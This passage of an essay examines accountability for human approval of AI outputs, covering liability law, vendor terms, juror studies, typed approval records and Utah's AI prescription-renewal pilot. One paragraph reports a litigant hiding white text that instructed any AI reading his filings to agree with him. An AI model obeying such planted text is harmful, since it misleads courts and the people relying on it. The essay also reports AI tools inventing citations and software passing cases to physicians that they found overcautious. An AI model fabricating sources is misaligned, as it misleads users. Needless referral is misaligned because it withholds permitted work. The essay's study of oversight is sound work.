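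Htin also observes that B, the burden of precaution, is practically infinite for a doctor who has to verify a pattern in a scan that no human can see. The hospital is better placed because it can test the software on scans with known diagnoses before anyone relies on it. Htin would require organisations to design the approver's job around what people can do, and would presume a developer negligent after unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognised standard.

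Europe is moving partway towards that presumption. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to Htin, it requires courts to presume that an AI system caused the harm if the system is too complex for the victim to explain. The victim must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool, but not someone wrongly refused a loan.

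### What vendors' terms leave to the user

Vendors of AI tools try to pass responsibility to their users by contract. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 require users to evaluate outputs, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. The terms also limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the limit is $240, even if a bad answer causes a much larger loss. GitHub's terms for its coding assistant, Copilot, leave users responsible for any suggestions they include in their code.

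A vendor can reasonably want the output checked by someone who knows how it will be used. But the user may have bought the tool to save the time a thorough check would take. The vendor can advertise speed to the manager while its terms assign the checking to the manager's staff.

Vendors accept responsibility when customers insist on it. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, provided they use its built-in safeguards. A large hospital or bank could try to negotiate similar protection against errors.

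A vendor's limit on liability binds only the people who accept it, and a patient never did. The EU directive also forbids companies to limit by contract what they owe an injured person. Using a separate vendor makes little difference to a patient with a contract claim, because the insurer made the promise. In the UnitedHealth case, the software comes from the same corporate group as the insurer.

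### How observers assign blame

A jury may blame an approver more or less than the legal rules suggest. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had American adults act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had missed it too, compared with about 73 per cent if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The figures for cancer were about 64 and 79 per cent. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the difference.

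Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found a similar imbalance in an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Doctors could protect themselves by accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but not by rejecting its advice to do something unusual.

These were written scenarios without lawyers' arguments or jury discussion, so the percentages won't carry over to real trials. But the results suggest that an approver who worries about a lawsuit is safer agreeing with the machine, which gives her less reason to use the independent judgement the organisation supposedly wants from her.

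People also seem inclined to blame the human more than the machine when both fail. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, found this for cars in which a person and software share control. The finding fits the reaction to the Uber crash and gives Elish's idea some experimental support, which her case studies can't provide.

Overseers judge themselves differently. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched a drone get into trouble ten times. Depending on their group, they could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions on the screen. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

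The people with a single option felt least responsible, but they did not hold the drone's developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared, at least in their minds, which is close to the gap that Matthias described. The single-option design was also the safest, because people made the most accurate decisions when the software had removed every wrong answer.

A company could misuse this result by adding a second, useless button to make its approvers feel responsible without giving them any more control. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them all couldn't save the drone.

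### Can both the approver and the organisation answer?

If approvers are liable for what they sign, they have a reason to refuse a sham role. An insurer that can't find a doctor willing to sign 50 denials in ten seconds has to hire more doctors or stop claiming that doctors make the decisions. The threat of liability works best on licensed professionals, who are hard to replace. A junior employee who refuses may lose the job to someone who needs it more. Liability is also much less of a threat if the employer agrees to pay any damages.

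Holding the organisation liable places responsibility on the party that set the workload. Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims ProPublica reported would have taken 50,000 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $7.5 million, compared with $15,000 for the 100 hours the doctors reportedly spent. Only the company could have decided to spend that money. But a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and employees who risk nothing themselves have little reason to object.

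The two can be combined if the organisation answers for the harm and the approver answers only for what she did with the time and information she had. For the approver with 400 files, there are three main possibilities:

- She had time to read the file and didn't. She and the organisation both answer for the error.
- She had no time, told her manager, and the manager ordered her to carry on. The organisation answers for the error, and perhaps the manager does too, but she doesn't.
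- She had no time, told nobody, and signed a statement that she had reviewed the file. The organisation answers for the error, and she answers for the false statement, as the robo-signers in the mortgage industry should have.

Vasquez would come under the first, and so would Uber.

German labour law already divides losses in a similar way. An employee who harms the employer pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for moderate negligence, and usually the full amount for gross negligence. English law is harsher in principle. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from its lorry driver the damages it owed to a man he had hit. Insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. If an organisation could use it against its approvers, it could set them an impossible workload and then recover the resulting losses from them.

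The second possibility, by contrast, is open to abuse by the employee, who could send her manager one email about the workload and then approve unread files for ten years. It would be fairer to excuse her only if she also stopped recording those files as reviewed.

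## How can the three responsibilities be assigned and recorded?

An approver who has too many files to read needs a way to record the unread ones as something other than reviewed, and a single "approve" button doesn't give her one. A better record would include what she decided, in what role, and which version of which document she decided on.

### Typed approval

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes such a record for packages of work that AI agents produce. The idea came from a failure in Liu's own research software. One release contained a ledger that supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, but the report in the same package recorded a 100-point success. The release had passed every automated check, including an audit meant to catch inconsistencies.

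Liu argues that human approvals need the same care. Checking the formulas in a converted spreadsheet, allowing someone to send it outside the company and accepting it on arrival involve different risks, so one click shouldn't stand for all of them. Each required approval must record:

- the type of decision
- the approver's role
- the exact version of the document
- its hash, a digital fingerprint that software computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters even a comma
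- the time

Nobody may reuse the approval for another document or another risk unless an explicit policy allows it.

Liu also gives each approval a scope, σ = (d, b), where d is how far-reaching a decision it can support and b is how much it allows the organisation to publish. An approval c covers an action a only if the action is within its limits on both counts:

σₐ ⪯ σ_c, meaning dₐ ⪯ d_c and bₐ ⪯ b_c

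Someone who approves one figure in one document therefore hasn't authorised the release of the whole package.

The list requires the approver's role but, oddly, not their name, so a forum might not know whom to question. FDA's rule on electronic signatures requires the name, so a company that followed both would have a good record. Liu hasn't yet compared the scheme with existing checks, and all three systems behind it come from the same research programme.

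### When the wrong version goes out

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece for the news site GovInsider, Hopkins uses a Florida case to argue that an approval must stay attached to the version people finally use. He writes that the lawyer's workflow in that case "included human checking", but the court was less sure that it did.

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal said that the lawyer Barry Leff had filed a petition full of false citations, including a non-existent case attributed to that court. Leff said that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and that he then checks every citation. This time, he claimed, he had removed the fake citations but made his final edits in the wrong file, so he filed the AI's first draft. The judges repeatedly called this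 account "alleged". They held that it didn't excuse his failure to verify the citations in the petition he filed, and on 12 August 2026 they referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

Since an amendment of 28 May, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court certifies that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). The certification applies to the document the court receives, so a lawyer who carefully checked a different draft has still made a false statement.

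If Leff's account is true, version binding would have helped. His software could have compared the fingerprints of the file he had checked and the file he was about to submit, and blocked the submission if they didn't match. But the draft he said he had meant to file, which he also gave the court, left out case law, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction. So with version binding he would have filed a petition that had real citations but was still wrong.

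A file's fingerprint (its hash) also can't show what the approver saw. Hopkins describes a Connecticut case in which a litigant hid white text on a white background in his filings, mostly instructions for any AI reading them to agree with him. The fingerprint of such a file covers the hidden text too, but an approver would have read only the visible part. The record therefore also needs to state what the approver looked at.

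### Three records for one footbridge

Suppose the footbridge firm has corrected its mistake. Version 2 of the report uses the right crowd load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre and a stronger beam, which can withstand 400 kilonewton-metres against the 350 it needs. The firm's three records might look like this:

| | R. Shah, checker | M. Olsen, project lead | J. Price, licensed engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
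| Type of decision | Review | Release to the client | Certification to the building authority |
| Document | Report, version 2, a41f… | Report, version 2, a41f… | Report, version 2, a41f… |
| Saw | The load section and the client's brief, version 1 | Shah's record, the list of open questions and the report's summary | The brief, the full report and her own recalculation |
| Decided | Not to stop the report | To release it for the permit application | To seal it |
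| Asserted | "The load of 5 matches page 3 of the brief. I did not check the beam." | "The required checks took place and no questions are open." | "The main beams can carry the crowd load in the brief." |
| Time | 11 May, 10:40 | 13 May, 15:05 | 14 May, 09:20 |

Nobody can mistake Shah's record for approval of the beam, and if the beam turns out to be too weak, Olsen can't claim that Shah had checked it.

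If Shah doesn't open the report within the two days, software should record "window closed, no response" as a machine attestation, so that Olsen knows nobody looked at it.

Suppose the supplier runs out of the stronger beam after Price has sealed the report, and a designer has the pipeline substitute one that withstands 340. Version 3 has a new fingerprint, so none of the three records covers it. Under Liu's scheme, a change to a frozen package sends it back to the building stage, and approvals with the old fingerprint become invalid. This is the right result because the new beam is too weak.

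Correcting the client's postcode would also change the fingerprint, but repeating every check for that would be wasteful. The firm could fingerprint the brief, load section, calculations and cover page separately, and link each record to the parts it depends on.

| Change after the seal | Shah's comparison of the loads | Olsen's release | Price's seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects the postcode on the cover | Stands | Lapses, since he released a different copy | Stands if it covers only the calculations |
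| The pipeline substitutes a weaker beam | Stands, since the load is the same | Lapses | Lapses |
| The client raises the load in the brief to 7 | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

The last change is the easiest to miss because the report hasn't changed and its fingerprint still matches. If the firm had fingerprinted only the report, it would appear to have three valid approvals for a beam that can't withstand the 450 now required. The records therefore also have to identify the version of the brief.

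Even after a record lapses inside the firm, the client and the building authority still have version 2, so somebody has to tell them about the change. Liu distinguishes a release that was valid when published from one that was never valid. Version 2 was valid, so it only needs replacing, whereas the original report, with its load of 3, would need a retraction.

### Three proposals for assigning the roles

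Typed approval determines what a record contains, but not which decisions need a person. Three other papers from 2026 go further into that question.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides an engineering project into small units and decides for each one whether AI may take part and how the firm will accept its work. Some units need only an automatic check. Where a person must judge an AI draft, Tan requires "authorized human release". An identified, authorized person must explicitly accept the draft, and the record must include what the AI contributed, the person's reasons and the evidence consulted.

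Tan tried this on an analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written program for the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that a more detailed calculation would give the same figures, so the procedure referred the question to an engineer instead of counting the stresses as passes. Tan doesn't claim that human acceptance makes a result correct, or that the trial showed the wing part to be safe.

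In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that software that reads only a system's own records can't always tell whether the system has kept to its goal, because two different situations can leave identical records. The footbridge report with a load of 3 would look the same whether the client had asked for 3 or 5, so a person or some other software has to supply the brief. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information or judgement enters.

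They sort tasks into five tiers, which can overlap:

1. For tasks that software can verify, people check the specification.
2. For tasks that allow statistical checks, people audit samples.
3. Long chains of actions need checkpoints, especially before anything irreversible.
4. People keep the authority to set and revise goals.
5. A person gives the final sign-off where the rules require someone answerable, as in medicine or the courts.

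For the third tier they calculate how far apart the checkpoints can be. If each step is right with a probability of at least p, given that the earlier ones were, and the whole stretch should be right with a probability of at least τ, the longest stretch is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this allows 13 steps between checks. But τ = 0.5 guarantees only a 50% chance of no errors between checks. Raising τ to 0.9 reduces the limit to 2 steps.

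*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the leading AI laboratories but proposes the same decision records for banks and hospitals. Every consequential decision would have a named owner. Before anyone acted on it, the record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether it could still be stopped or undone. Somebody would later add the outcome. If it was bad, a review would judge the decision by what its owner knew and how they dealt with warnings, so a reasonable decision with a bad outcome would be defensible.

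| | What it guarantees if people follow it | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | No AI draft goes out as finished work without an authorised person's recorded acceptance, where the task requires one | That the person judged it well |
| Li and colleagues | Someone has worked out what outside information each task needs and who must supply it | That the ratings of tasks are sound, and that the signer has enough evidence, time and power |
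| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A named person can be asked about the decision and any warnings | That somebody will ask, and that the answer will have consequences |

A company could reasonably use Li's tiers to decide where it needs a signer, Tan's rule for the release, and Rosenbacke's record for the objections. It would still have to check whether its signers notice mistakes, for instance with seeded-error tests. Li and colleagues come closest to requiring this, because they want organisations to measure how well checks correct errors in the actual workplace.

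### When there are too many cases

Keeping these records does not give an approver more time. The approver in the earlier example has 400 cases a day, 20 of them wrong. She can properly read 40 cases and catches 60 per cent of the errors in those. Her employer has four options.

The employer can cap the volume at 40 cases a day. Those cases contain 2 errors on average, and she catches 1.2 of them. The backlog then grows by 360 cases a day unless the employer hires more people or sends fewer cases through the pipeline.

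The employer can release everything and have the reviewer read a random sample of 40 files a day. She then catches the same 1.2 errors and the other 18.8 go out, but the employer can estimate the system's error rate. Over ten days she would find about 12 errors in 400 files. If tests show that she catches 60 per cent of errors, the true error rate is probably near 5 per cent.

It can ask her to approve the whole batch under a rule fixed in advance, such as releasing it only if she finds no more than three errors in her 40 files. A normal batch would pass about 97 per cent of the time. If errors in the batch tripled to 60, it would fail about half the time. Romanchuk and Bondar's responsibility vacuum depends on nobody answering for whole batches, so a batch approver removes one of its conditions. She can vouch that the sample met the limit, but not that each case is right.

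Finally, it can stop approving individual cases and instead name an owner for the system, who sets the acceptable error rate, has people check samples and can switch the system off. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date on which it stops unless someone renews it. Individual cases then go out by default, but a person has to approve the system as a whole before it can run.

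| | Errors that go out in a day | Cases left waiting | Honest record for one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 40 | 0.8 | 360 | "I judged this case" |
| Sample of 40 | 18.8 | 0 | "Nobody read this case", for nine in ten |
| Batch approval | 18.8 if the batch passes | 0, or the whole batch if it fails | "This case was in a batch that met the limit" |
| System owner, with the same sample | 18.8 | 0 | "The system was running within its approved limits" |

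The cap is the only option that ensures an approver has judged each released case. As with the insurer's letters, the delay is worthwhile only if errors are serious. Otherwise, checking a sample of cases and naming a system owner is probably enough.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to move from the first kind of oversight to the last. In a pilot that began around the start of 2026, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months.

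Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a system in which a physician must review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent. The physician's role changes from approving each renewal to auditing the system.

News reports in January described a programme without physician involvement, but that applies only to the later stage. The state's first five months of results come from cases that physicians still reviewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

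| | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%), wanting more information such as lab results |
| Software passed the case to a physician | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%), finding this overcautious |

The physicians only wanted to know more about the 65 renewals, so the renewals weren't necessarily wrong. But if the software performed the same way under the 10 per cent sample, about 58 such renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

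The 91 per cent figure may also be too high. The physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so if it missed a new medicine, they probably wouldn't have known about it either. Li and colleagues describe this problem. A patient's existing health record could supply the missing information, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

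Even a perfect score on 250 renewals would prove less than it seems to. Tan gives a formula for the case where reviewers find no errors in k independent outputs. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For k = 250 this is about 1.2 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes 299 error-free outputs, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The result also applies only to the software version the reviewers tested. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes after the first approval with much less scrutiny.

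Mello also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system, so an injured patient might receive money, but insurance doesn't determine who has to explain the error. Utah has planned the sampling that a system owner would need, and it should also state clearly who that owner is.

The state's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that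 by October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems had signed on. The five-month results don't show how well the software works once physicians stop reviewing each renewal.

### Objections

This record-keeping takes time, but most of that time goes to checking, which the organisation should have been doing anyway if it claimed to review the work. Hopkins points out that a tool may save ten minutes of drafting, but its output may then need fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced employee. Software can fill in the version, fingerprint, role and time, so the approver might need to write only a sentence for the record.

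More approvals aren't always worth the extra work, though. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers in which the paper's owner controls all eight approval gates. In the paper's test, AI models invented up to 25 per cent of their citations without the system's rules, but none with the rules, which tied each claim to approved evidence. This result supports the rules, but it doesn't show that a person needs to approve a paper eight times.

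Another fair objection is that signing causes delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions, and claim that none of them is slower for it. They give no measurements, and if signing makes someone look again, it must take some time. The delay is worst when a late change cancels approvals already given. The footbridge firm could avoid some of this by confirming that the beam is in stock before asking Price to seal the report.

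Organisations can also keep records for show. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log an objection after the decision to appear to have listened. Reliable timestamps would expose this. The researchers also propose publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, but managers could inflate that number by raising trivial objections and accepting them. Typed approval could make the problem worse, because a record with a role, a time and a fingerprint looks convincing even if nobody opened the file.

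The most serious objection is that automatic renewal could harm the patient. The Utah board argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, adjusting doses and watching for side effects and new drug interactions. A patient whose prescription is renewed automatically may lose the one occasion when a doctor would have noticed a problem. The state can answer that the software may not start new drugs or change a treatment, and that it sends doubtful cases to a physician instead of refusing them. These limits are a real safeguard, but a weaker one than in health insurance, because a wrong renewal can harm the patient, whereas wrongly approving a treatment usually costs the insurer money.

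A system owner can't judge this patient's case individually, but a physician could do so on request, with the power to change the result. If 1 patient in 50 asked, 400 renewals a day would produce 8 such cases, which one person could handle. But patients who don't know that anything is wrong won't ask, so the reviewers who check the random sample should contact some of the patients in it as well as reading what the software recorded about them.
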